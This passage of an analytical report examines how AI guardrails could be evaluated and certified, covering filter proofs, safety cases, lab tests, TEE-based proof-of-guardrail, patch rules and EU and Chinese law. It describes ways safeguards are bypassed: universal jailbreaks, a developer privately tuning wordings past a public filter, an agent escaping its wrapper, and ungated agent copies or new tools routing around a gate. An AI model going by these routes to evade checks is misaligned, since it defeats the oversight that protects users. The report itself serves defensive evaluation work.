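Checking several versions of each message can increase false alarms. If each version of a harmless message has a 0.1% chance of triggering one, the method may block up to 2.1% of harmless messages. It also needs much more computation if the attacker can add text elsewhere. For a 200-token message that may contain one inserted block of up to 20 tokens at any position, the filter would have to check about 3,800 versions.

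The proven claim is also narrow. It does not cover requests that an attacker rewords, translates or spreads over several messages, or requests that the filter fails to recognise in their plain form. If the filter recognises 95% of a sample of plain requests, the proof guarantees that it will block at least 95% of that sample when any short ending is added, but the 95% figure still comes from testing.

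An evaluator could accept such a proof as strong evidence that a filter meets a requirement about added endings, but a buyer who took "certified robust" to mean that the filter is hard to fool would be badly misled.

### The UK principles

Error rates and proofs do not establish how much protection is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps developers can use to decide this. The steps apply to misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The table compares the steps with a Common Criteria evaluation.

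| Step in the UK principles | Nearest equivalent in the Common Criteria | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirements, ideally with the attackers and assumptions | Threats, assumptions and functional requirements in the security target | The requirements can be much broader |
| Describe the planned safeguards | The product's description in the security target | The plan can include controls on who gets access, and upkeep after release |
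| Document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient | Assurance requirements, testing and vulnerability analysis | The developer chooses the evidence |
| Plan regular reassessment | Procedures for fixing flaws and maintaining a certificate | Reassessment is part of the basic process |
| Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient | The verdicts of the laboratory and the certification body | The developer decides, preferably with outside review |

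The difference is clearest in the first step, where the institute suggests turning a usage policy against malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent users from being able to" carry them out. This requirement states the purpose well, but it is too vague to evaluate under the Common Criteria.

The institute recommends that outside parties gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence, but it does not require an accredited laboratory or a certificate. The principles are therefore closer to a guide for writing and supporting a security target than to a certification scheme.

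### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a class of risks above a set threshold.

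The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones: that the assistant can cause harm at that level only by helping novices through one known route, that tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, that the developer will respond within a month if the risk approaches the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or company policy.

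Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how long each person takes to get a given number of answers. The red-teamers must be more skilled on average than the expected attackers, at least as well equipped, and well paid for success. A separate test estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans.

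A quantitative model turns these times into an estimate of risk. In the notation of Clymer and colleagues, *Q* is the number of requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get *r* requests past them. If *p* is the probability of success after a given time, then

*p* with safeguards, after *r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*) days = *p* without safeguards, after *r* ÷ *Q* days

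For example, an attacker who needs 100 answers and asks five questions a day might have a 1% chance of success after 20 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same 1% chance. The developer then estimates how many people would persist that long. If half of all attackers would work for 20 days but only one in twenty would work for 80, the safeguards reduce the number who reach a 1% chance of success by a factor of ten.

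Common Criteria evaluators also consider an attacker's time, but they produce only a score. The safety case also estimates how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. It therefore addresses whether the safeguards are adequate to the danger, which a security target mostly assumes, but its conclusion depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative.

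One assumption is that attackers work independently. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra 60 days could fall to almost nothing for everyone at once. In the researchers' simulated example of this, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. That would still be too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers or a few days, a problem the researchers leave open.

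The imaginary developer also retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. This is sensible, but a certificate that applies to one exact version would be out of date within a day. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process "rather than a one-time certification". A scheme for learned filters could perhaps certify the retraining process and require every new version to pass a fixed set of tests, but those tests would not show that a new version resists new attacks.

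Some developers have published parts of such an argument. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of company practices by AI Lab Watch, says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic have outlined their safeguards against biological misuse reasonably well and given decent evidence that the safeguards are robust.

Comparing companies' safeguards is harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends shared benchmarks that also measure false alarms, and separate results for each major way a company offers a model, since the safeguards may differ between them. It also sketches "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These would resemble the Common Criteria's levels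 of vulnerability analysis, but would cover access controls and monitoring as well as filters.

### Independent tests in 2026

Two commercial laboratories, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, announced tests of AI guardrails in March 2026. Both laboratories measure how products perform against attacks, as CyberRatings does for firewalls, and do not issue Common Criteria certificates.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) has 32 scenarios. Twenty-four cover threats such as planted instructions, leaked personal data and poisoned documents. The other eight test for false alarms, for instance by submitting security training material that discusses attacks, or a 16-digit number that is not a payment card. SecureIQLab uses the vendor's recommended default settings, which are probably closer to what most customers run than the certified firewall's special mode.

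For each threat, a product earns 100% if it blocks and logs the attack, 75% if it only blocks it, 25% if it only logs it, and nothing if it does neither. This rewards products that help customers investigate attacks, but it also means the score is not a block rate. Before any weighting, a product that blocks and logs 60% of attacks and only logs the rest would score 70%, the same as a product that blocks and logs 70% and neither blocks nor logs the rest.

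SecureIQLab's test excludes standalone firewalls for agents, so it would also not suit the e-mail gate in the draft security target. However, one scenario does cover unsafe actions that a manipulated model triggers.

SecureIQLab (2026) says in a press release that it pays for the test and that vendors have no influence on the results. If so, this avoids the conflict of interest in the Common Criteria, where the vendor pays the laboratory. Vendors can review and dispute preliminary results, but SecureIQLab makes the final decision. It planned to publish before the Black Hat USA security conference. AMTSO, an industry body for security testing, lists the publication date as 20 July 2026 in its register entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026).

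The methodology NSS Labs announced in April covers more of what agents do. Its eight areas include tool use, policy enforcement and performance under load. NSS Labs (2026) promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations and says vendors will not see all the test cases in advance. Withholding test cases makes it harder to tune a product to the test, but also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The number of variations is little help in judging how precise the results are unless NSS Labs also reports how many different attacks they came from.

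NSS Labs tailors its tests to the features each vendor documents, and does not intend to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, but buyers will have to check which features NSS Labs tested before comparing two results.

NSS Labs' funding is less clear than SecureIQLab's, because its April announcement does not state who pays for the tests. NSS Labs (2026) names Keysight, a maker of test equipment, as its lead partner. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on the subject. AWS and Microsoft both sell guardrails, so their support could create a conflict of interest if NSS Labs tests their products. The spring announcements from both laboratories contain methods and timetables but no measured error rates.

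## How can a user tell that the certified version is the one running?

Users usually cannot tell. A certificate applies to one version with one set of settings, and both tend to change soon after a customer installs the product. Certification schemes can extend a certificate to a changed version, but users still have to find out which version is running on a particular machine. For some guardrails, users could check this with attestation, a signed statement from hardware that identifies the exact code that was running.

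### Patches and drift

Suppose the vendor of the e-mail gate in the draft security target learns that the gate misreads one kind of address, and releases a patch. Customers who install the patch leave the evaluated configuration, because the laboratory never examined the new version. If they don't install it, they stay on the certified version with a flaw that attackers can now read about. Patel observes that certificates are maintained at the pace of the certification scheme, while patches have to keep pace with exploits. Installing the patch is almost always safer, and NIAP encourages customers of the Palo Alto Networks firewall to do so.

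Settings change too. An administrator may allow an old encryption method for one outdated program, or switch something off while troubleshooting and forget to switch it back on. Patel points out that no warning appears when such a change takes a product out of its evaluated configuration, and that nobody is assigned to watch for it.

Customers sometimes ask for a way to run a product outside its evaluated configuration. If the vendor provides one, two customers can run the same certified version with only one of them in that configuration. In one American maintenance report, CCEVS describes a new option in a product that handles requests for digital certificates. If customers disable the option, the product accepts requests signed with older methods, including the outdated SHA-1, but no longer runs in the mode that NIAP requires. The vendor, ISC, added the option for customers whose programs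 could not yet meet the stricter rule. It rated the change as minor, which seems fair because the evaluated mode still works as before.

### Minor and major changes

Assurance continuity is the Common Criteria's procedure for dealing with changes without repeating the whole evaluation. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, sets out the minimum rules. Some details may have changed since, because the Swedish scheme now follows a version from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). In the 2021 version, the procedure is roughly as follows:

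1. The vendor lists every difference between the changed product and the certified one.
2. For each difference, it checks which of its evidence it has to update, such as design documents, manuals or test results.
3. It tests the changed product and records its conclusions in an impact analysis report.
4. The certification body reads the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major.

If the changes are minor, the certification body adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short maintenance report. Usually no laboratory tests the product again. If the changes are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing old results where they still apply, and the certification body issues a new certificate.

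A change is major, however small, if it affects the evidence so much that evaluators should repeat some of their work. A vendor can therefore change more of a product without a new evaluation if the laboratory examined less of it. For example, CCDB counts a change to the source code of an EAL1 product as minor, because evaluators at EAL1 never see the source code.

CCDB also warns that several minor changes can add up to a major one. This matters for products like the Palo Alto Networks firewall, whose 2026 update added 44 features, each rated minor.

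Maintenance normally ends two years after certification and covers only changes to the product or its surroundings. If researchers publish a new attack on a product that has not changed, the vendor can request a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis. If the product fails, the vendor can keep the certificate by publishing the result, including the lower level of resistance. Otherwise, the certificate moves to the archive.

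### Europe's rules on patches

The European scheme, the EUCC, has more specific rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may weaken the assurance expressed in the certificate. One of its examples is a change that fixes an exploitable vulnerability, so the patches customers need most urgently call for a re-evaluation.

To reduce the delay, a vendor can have its procedure for releasing patches certified together with the product. The laboratory checks that the patch mechanism works as claimed, and that changes to parts outside the target of evaluation cannot affect the security of what is inside. The vendor may then release patches under this procedure. The scheme's original 2024 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the vendor five working days to take the next step:

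| What the patch does | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the target of evaluation | Report the patch to the certification body, which leaves the certificate as it is |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Send the patch to the laboratory for review |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Send the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, but customers can have it in the meantime |

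The last row largely solves the patch dilemma for the worst flaws, because customers get the fix at once and the evaluation follows later. But if a newly discovered flaw has no critical effects and fixing it requires a major change, the vendor has to go through the ordinary review of its certificate. This gap could matter because attackers can combine several lesser flaws.

### What 25 maintenance updates contained

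In their study matching certificates with known vulnerabilities, Janovsky and colleagues also looked for products that had a vulnerability after certification and later received a maintenance update. They found 25 such updates and read the public documents. All 25 included some vulnerability analysis, but three findings troubled the researchers.

In one update, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in its product and changed the manual to make sure the feature stayed off. Another update, three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were public before the product was certified, so the certified version presumably contained known flaws from the start. According to several other updates, the vulnerabilities were outside the target of evaluation, but the reasons are in the impact analysis reports, which only the vendor and the certification body see.

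Those vendors may have been right, but customers cannot check the argument. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that schemes publish the impact analysis reports and list every vulnerability that the vendor considered. This seems a modest request, since vendors could first remove trade secrets, as they are already allowed to do in maintenance reports. The 25 cases are too few to show how common these practices are.

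### What counts as a change to a guardrail?

A guardrail can change in more ways than a firewall can, and some of those changes happen outside the guardrail. The table applies CCDB's guidelines to the e-mail gate and to a learned filter with a certified error rate. The ratings are judgements, and a certification body might disagree with some of them.

| What changes | E-mail gate | Learned filter |
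|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | The gate has none | Major, because any decision may change |
| Threshold | The gate has none | Major, because the error rates change |
| Policy | A new approved address is ordinary use. Accepting whole domains would be major | A new category of forbidden content would be major |
| The agent's tools | The gate stays the same, but the agent may gain a way around it | The filter may receive kinds of text that nobody tested |
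| The agent's underlying model | No effect on the gate | Major if the filter reads the model's internal signals. Otherwise the error rate may still change |

Impact analysis traces each change to the evidence it affects. This is feasible for a few edited lines in a policy gate, but nobody can trace how retraining altered a filter's individual decisions. After retraining, the vendor therefore has to repeat both the error-rate tests and the search for attacks.

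A new tool or model changes the gate's surroundings. CCDB treats a change to a product's surroundings as probably minor if the interface between them stays the same. But giving the e-mail agent a calendar tool would open a way around the gate without changing the gate's code or interface. The gate's vendor may never hear about the new tool, so the customer has to check whether the assumptions still hold.

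### Products without a fixed version

Patel lists certification under continuous delivery as an open problem. Developers who work this way release new versions every week or even every day, but an evaluation takes months, so the certified version would be long out of date when the certificate appeared. Customers of online services also cannot set up an evaluated configuration themselves, because the vendor runs the only copy and keeps changing it.

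One possible solution is to certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them. Another is to certify a small, stable core and let everything around it change. Patel thinks either approach would make a certificate mean less than it does now, and that neither is ready for certification schemes to use. The second looks more promising for AI agents, because a policy gate does not have to change when the model behind it does.

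It would help much less with a learned filter, because the most important part of the filter is what changes. Patel adds that Common Criteria requirements work best as lists that testers can check item by item, such as the encryption methods a device supports. A learned filter has no such list, so Patel is unsure what a functional requirement for one should state. A certified error rate would apply only to the weights that the laboratory tested.

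For ordinary products, Patel's main practical suggestion is a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years, and some vendors already supply tools that check the configuration. An honest administrator could use the command to notice when the configuration has changed. It would be much less useful to an outsider, since someone who has modified the software can also make the command give a false report.

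### Proof that a guardrail ran

People who use an agent on somebody else's server are in exactly that position. The agent's developer may advertise a guardrail but skip it, or run a weakened copy. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a solution based on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. It works like this:

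1. The developer puts a public guardrail and its settings inside a wrapper program, whose source code is also public. The agent's inputs, outputs and, where relevant, tool calls all go through the wrapper.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and calculates its hash, which would almost certainly be different if anyone had altered the program. This hash is the wrapper's measurement, *m*.
3. The wrapper then loads the agent. The measurement does not include the agent, so the developer can keep its prompts secret.
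4. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *r*.
5. The wrapper calculates a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The TEE puts *m* and *d* into a document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot reach.
6. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published source code, and compares *d* with the hash of the message and response.

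Without the signature check, the developer could invent the whole document. Without the check on *m*, they could remove the guardrail's rules and still get a genuine signature. Without the check on *d*, they could attach a genuine document from another conversation.

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. They then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check detected the tampering every time. This is good evidence that they implemented the checks correctly, but they did not try to break the TEE or escape from the wrapper, which a capable attacker would probably attempt first.

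The TEE also slowed the agent down. The researchers measured this with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
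| Agent's response in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document took about another 100 milliseconds, and the user's check took about five. The times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. With Llama Guard, the total delay is about one second if the steps run one after another, which most people chatting with an agent would probably accept.

The computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 instead of $0.0104), mainly because the TEE has to keep the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. Running the agent continuously would cost about $140 a month instead of $8, before any charges for the model. The difference would be minor for a company but might matter to a hobbyist.

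### What the proof leaves out

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe content. An agent could therefore give an unsafe answer that the filter missed, together with a valid proof that the filter had checked it.

A malicious developer can make this happen on purpose. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can try different wordings in private until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that offers its users false advice while presenting valid proofs. In the Common Criteria's scoring of attacks, this developer would have unlimited access to the guardrail and need only public knowledge of it, so only time, expertise and equipment would add points.

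The wrapper may also have flaws. The agent runs inside the TEE, but nobody outside has examined it, since it is not part of the measurement. If it can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not executable code. This would block the most obvious way to bypass the guardrail but exclude agents that need their own programs.

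Users also have to trust the company behind the hardware, in this case AWS, to measure the wrapper correctly and protect the signing key. Jin and colleagues argue that the developer already relies on its cloud provider, so the system avoids adding a separate auditor. That is convenient for the developer, but the user has to trust AWS without necessarily having chosen it.

The wrapper called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that made the call but not the filter's weights. If OpenRouter had switched to a different model, *m* would have stayed the same and every check would still have succeeded. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model. The developer could avoid this by running the filter inside the TEE, but that would require a more expensive computer,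 because Llama Guard's eight billion parameters would need about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each.

Attestable audits, which Schnabl and colleagues proposed in 2025, prove that the model a user is talking to has passed certain safety tests, according to Jin and colleagues. They provide evidence about the model's behaviour, at least on those tests, whereas proof-of-guardrail establishes only that the guardrail ran. But a changed model needs a new audit. With proof-of-guardrail, a developer can replace the agent's model as often as it likes and keep using a guardrail that others have already tested.

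### Combining a certificate with an attestation

Someone still has to decide which guardrails are good enough. Jin and colleagues expect researchers to reach a shared judgement by benchmarking guardrails and trying to attack them, because most users will not read the source code. A certification body could provide part of that judgement.

For the e-mail gate, the laboratory could calculate the measurement of the version it tested, and the certification body could print that measurement on the certificate. The company would run the gate in a TEE and attach to each message a signed document containing the running gate's measurement. The recipient's software would then compare this measurement with the one on the certificate.

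This would also make changes visible, because after the company installed a patch, the measurement would not match until the certification body listed the new version. CCDB already requires a unique identifier for every version that a certificate covers, and the measurement could serve as that identifier. For an urgent patch under the European rules, the list could mark the new version as "re-evaluation in progress", and recipients could decide whether to accept it.

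The company could build settings that rarely change into the measured program, as Jin and colleagues do. The list of approved recipients may change every day, so the gate could instead add a hash of the current list to each signed document.

Even together, a certificate and an attestation would leave some questions about the gate open:

| Question | Certificate | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gate meet its requirements? | Yes, as far as the laboratory tested | No evidence |
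| Did the certified version check this message? | No evidence | Yes, if the TEE is sound |
| Are the approved recipients the right ones? | Assumed | Identifies the list at most |
| Can the agent send data by another route? | Assumed to be impossible | No evidence |
| Is the hardware provider trustworthy? | Assumed | Assumed |

The other route could even be a second copy of the same agent, which the company runs without the gate. Every message from the first copy would still carry a valid proof. Honest recipients could reject messages that lack a proof, but an attacker who had tricked the second copy into sending company data would accept the data without one.

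## Which schemes and laws could certify a guardrail now?

A European laboratory could probably evaluate a policy gate under the EUCC today, using a security target that the vendor wrote. A search in October 2026 found no protection profile, certificate or working group for AI guardrails, but the search was far from complete. Most of the other laws and schemes that might apply assess something larger, such as a service, a company or its management.

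### Is there a profile for guardrails?

*Archived Protection Profiles*, on the official Common Criteria website, lists the profiles that national schemes have withdrawn, by product type. None of the 131 profiles in the nine categories from access control to mobile devices mentions AI in its title.

This is weak evidence because a new profile would be on the website's current list, not in the archive. The search did not cover that list or NIAP's lists of approved profiles and profiles in development. It also left out ENISA, the Korean, Japanese and Singaporean schemes, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also BSI, but unrelated to the British standards body). A guardrail profile or working group could exist in any of these places.

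The archive has some precedents, including 17 profiles for intrusion detection and profiles for anti-virus software that American authorities issued in 2006 and 2007. Like a learned filter, these products look for attacks that nobody can list completely, so people have written profiles for detectors without an exact definition of "malicious". But a profile can require a detector to scan its input and raise alarms without limiting how many attacks it misses.

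The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is guidance for organisations, so a laboratory cannot certify a product against it. Its name makes it easy to mistake for a guardrail profile. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it builds on a voluntary framework for managing cybersecurity risks. The project has since changed its name, and NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", lists working sessions on it in April and May 2026.

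### Chinese standards for agents

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is working on several documents about AI agents. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, published the agenda of the committee's spring meetings. The agenda lists a draft of general security requirements for agent applications, and proposals on basic agent security and on how agents process data. One speaker's subject was "An Insurance-Like Behavioral Constraint for AI Agents", which sounds like a guardrail, but no standard on the agenda has a matching title.

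The draft on agent applications will become mandatory. In a notice dated 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China (2026) gave the three organisations writing it 18 months to finish, until about the end of 2027. One of them is China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Judging by its title, the standard covers the whole application, although it could include requirements for guardrails.

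On 1 July, TC260 also issued guidelines for organisations that deploy agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*, 2026). Four weeks later, it opened a two-week public consultation on security requirements for interactions between agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*, 2026).

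*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at China Mobile, proposes testing agents with 55 metrics in four groups, using static tests, dynamic tests and simulated attacks. It was submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires in January 2027. The benchmark also measures whole agents, so if an agent doesn't send a stolen file, its score may not show whether the gate blocked the message or the model never tried to send it.

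Chinese-language searches for a test of guardrail products were inconclusive.

### The EUCC

The EUCC is the most direct European route because it certifies products and does not always require a protection profile. The vendor of the e-mail gate could take the draft security target to an accredited laboratory now. The scheme's 2024 regulation mostly reserves the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis for listed product types, such as smart cards. The gate could normally reach AVA_VAN.3, which is enough for the EAL4 suggested in the draft.

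The certificate would get less recognition elsewhere. Under the international recognition arrangement, countries generally recognise an evaluation without a jointly developed profile only up to EAL2. In the United States, NIAP would not accept the gate until someone wrote a profile for it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets cybersecurity requirements for most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main duties start on 11 December 2027.

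A product's core function determines who checks it. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves. For "important" products in class I, they may do this only if they fully apply recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme. Products in class II always need an outside assessment. An EU cybersecurity certificate may also meet this requirement once the Commission has approved the scheme for that purpose.

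The Act has no category for AI guardrails. The table gives the closest category for each type, assuming the vendor sells the guardrail as a separate product. A regulator could disagree with these judgements.

| Guardrail | Closest category | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Network limit | Firewalls, class II | Outside body |
| Sandbox | Hypervisors and container runtime systems, class II | Outside body |
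| Policy gate for e-mail or payments | Possibly firewalls, otherwise none | Outside body or manufacturer |
| Learned filter on text | Probably none | Manufacturer |

The last two rows depend on how broadly regulators interpret "firewall". SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk* (2026) distinguishes AI security products, which deal with natural language and agents' actions, from web application firewalls, which block malicious web traffic. A vendor could use this distinction to argue that its filter is not a firewall, and so avoid an outside assessment.

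Vendors can also avoid one by selling the guardrail as part of another product. If a company builds the e-mail gate into its agent, the class depends on the agent's core function, not the gate's. If an AI company uses a filter only on its own servers, as part of an online service, the Act may not apply.

Even a strict assessment would mainly show that the guardrail is secure as software. The Act requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, to keep out unauthorised users and to receive security updates. It does not limit the share of harmful requests a filter may miss.

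### The AI Act and its "safety component"

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some safety components. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

Few guardrails would qualify, although this sounds like a description of one. A learned filter that stops an agent from sending dangerous commands to a gas network could be high-risk, because the Act lists safety components in the supply of gas. A filter that only stops an agent from leaking customer data probably would not be, because a company's customer database is not usually critical infrastructure. Even if it were, the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

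A policy gate may not count as an AI system under the Act. According to the preamble, the term should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Policy gates are the easiest guardrails to certify, but they therefore mostly fall outside the Act unless they are part of a larger high-risk system. An assessment of that larger system should then take the gate into account.

The provider of the gas network's filter would also do its own assessment, since the Act does not require an outside body to assess AI for critical infrastructure. Some products, such as lifts and some machinery, already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. If they contain AI, the AI requirements become part of that assessment.

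In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The delay was partly due to late harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The first to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it would help little in testing a particular guardrail.

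### Schemes that assess something larger

China's GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard for generative AI services such as chatbots, took effect in November 2025. According to the contents list in SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), it covers training data, the model and safety measures, with an annex on assessment methods filling more than half of its pages. In CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

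TC260-003, an earlier TC260 document from 2024, shows what such an assessment can involve. The assessor draws at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of acceptable questions. The assessment therefore measures both missed refusals and wrongful refusals, which many filter tests don't do. However, a service could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass.

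ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and follows up on problems. They might ask for the e-mail gate's test records but would not normally test the gate themselves.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of large AI developers, and California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors. A register could help buyers find an auditor and report misconduct, but it does not specify what the auditor should test.

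In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). How much the auditors find will depend on what the companies let them examine.

OpenAI has called for developers to prepare a safety case before they train a frontier model, one of the most capable models. The filters for the finished product may not exist by then, but the sandbox that confines the model during training has to work from the start. A safety case could include evidence that the sandbox works.

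To compare these schemes, suppose the e-mail gate checks only the visible "To" and "Cc" lines and so misses blind copies. The last column of the table gives an estimate of whether each assessment would detect this fault.

| Scheme or proposal | Object assessed | Assessor | Mandatory? | Would it detect the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUCC | The gate, within a stated boundary | Laboratory and certification body | No | Very likely, if the security target specifies delivery addresses |
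| Cyber Resilience Act | The product that contains the gate | Manufacturer or outside body | Yes, from December 2027 | Possibly |
| AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Provider or outside body | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Possibly, if the gate is part of such a system |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | A generative AI service | Provider or a firm it hires | Formally recommended | Unlikely, but it could detect a weak text filter |
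| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Certification body | No | Unlikely |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large AI developer | Outside auditor | For developers it covers | Unlikely, unless the auditor tests individual safeguards |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | State agency | For auditors it covers | No |
| White House accord | A company's internal controls | External auditor | No | Unlikely |
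| OpenAI's proposal | A planned training run | Developer, ideally with outside review | Not currently | No, since the gate is not part of the training run |

The broader assessments could use a narrow certificate. If a company relies on the e-mail gate, an auditor could accept an EUCC certificate as evidence that the gate works. The auditor could then use the time saved to check the certificate's assumptions, such as that the agent has no other way to send mail.

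### The case for a guardrail profile

The arguments for and against a guardrail profile come mostly from experience with other products. Patel discusses the Common Criteria in general and does not argue for or against one.

Patel observes that exact conformance makes products comparable, which would be one benefit of a profile. Without a profile, one vendor might claim that its gate checks "recipients" and another that its gate checks "delivery addresses", and a buyer might not notice the difference. A profile could require both gates to check delivery addresses and could prescribe the same test with a blind copy for both.

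Vendors would also know the tests in advance. Patel compares an evaluation to an exam whose questions are public, and estimates that one engineer can check a product against a profile in about a week. A vendor that found the blind-copy fault this way could fix it before paying a laboratory. Some vendors might run this check even if they never applied for a certificate.

Procurement would give them a reason to apply. Patel notes that in the United States, certification against NIAP's profiles determines which products agencies can buy for national security systems. Rolf (2025), the programme's director, writes in *US NIAP Overview* that one of its tasks is to make sure evaluated commercial products are available for these systems, and that it covers more than 250 such products. If NIAP adopted a guardrail profile, an agency could require conformance in one line of a tender, without writing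 its own tests.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that a certificate could create false confidence. Patel writes that the certificate reduces everything the evaluators learned to the word "certified". Patel also cites the security economists Anderson and Fuloria, who argue that poor incentives can turn certification into "security theatre". The risk may be greater for guardrails than for firewalls, because a buyer could easily take "certified AI guardrail" to mean that the agent is safe.

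Patel raises the possibility of machine-readable certificates that include the evaluated configuration and the extent of the search for vulnerabilities. If an administrator connected a new tool to the agent, the company's software could then warn them that the certificate applies only if the agent has no other way to send mail. But Patel doubts that purchasing departments would read the extra information.

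Another objection is that a start-up selling a small policy gate may not be able to afford an evaluation, which takes months to years. If large customers insisted on certificates, the market could shift towards established vendors whose gates are no better. A narrow profile would reduce the work, but the vendor would still have to pay a laboratory and write documents.

The profile could also become outdated. Patel notes that people have complained for forty years that evaluations are too slow for product cycles. The Common Criteria archive has mixed evidence on how quickly schemes revise profiles. The Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumed that users were not hostile, dates from October 1999, and the British scheme archived it only in March 2013. The scheme archived at least seven others that day, including the one for PIN terminals, so this was probably a general clear-out and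 not a response to new attacks.

Other profiles changed much faster. American authorities issued three versions of their profile for mobile devices within eleven months in 2013 and 2014. A committee working at this speed could keep up with new kinds of tools for agents, especially if the profile covered only policy gates, but not with a learned filter that its developers retrain daily on new jailbreaks.

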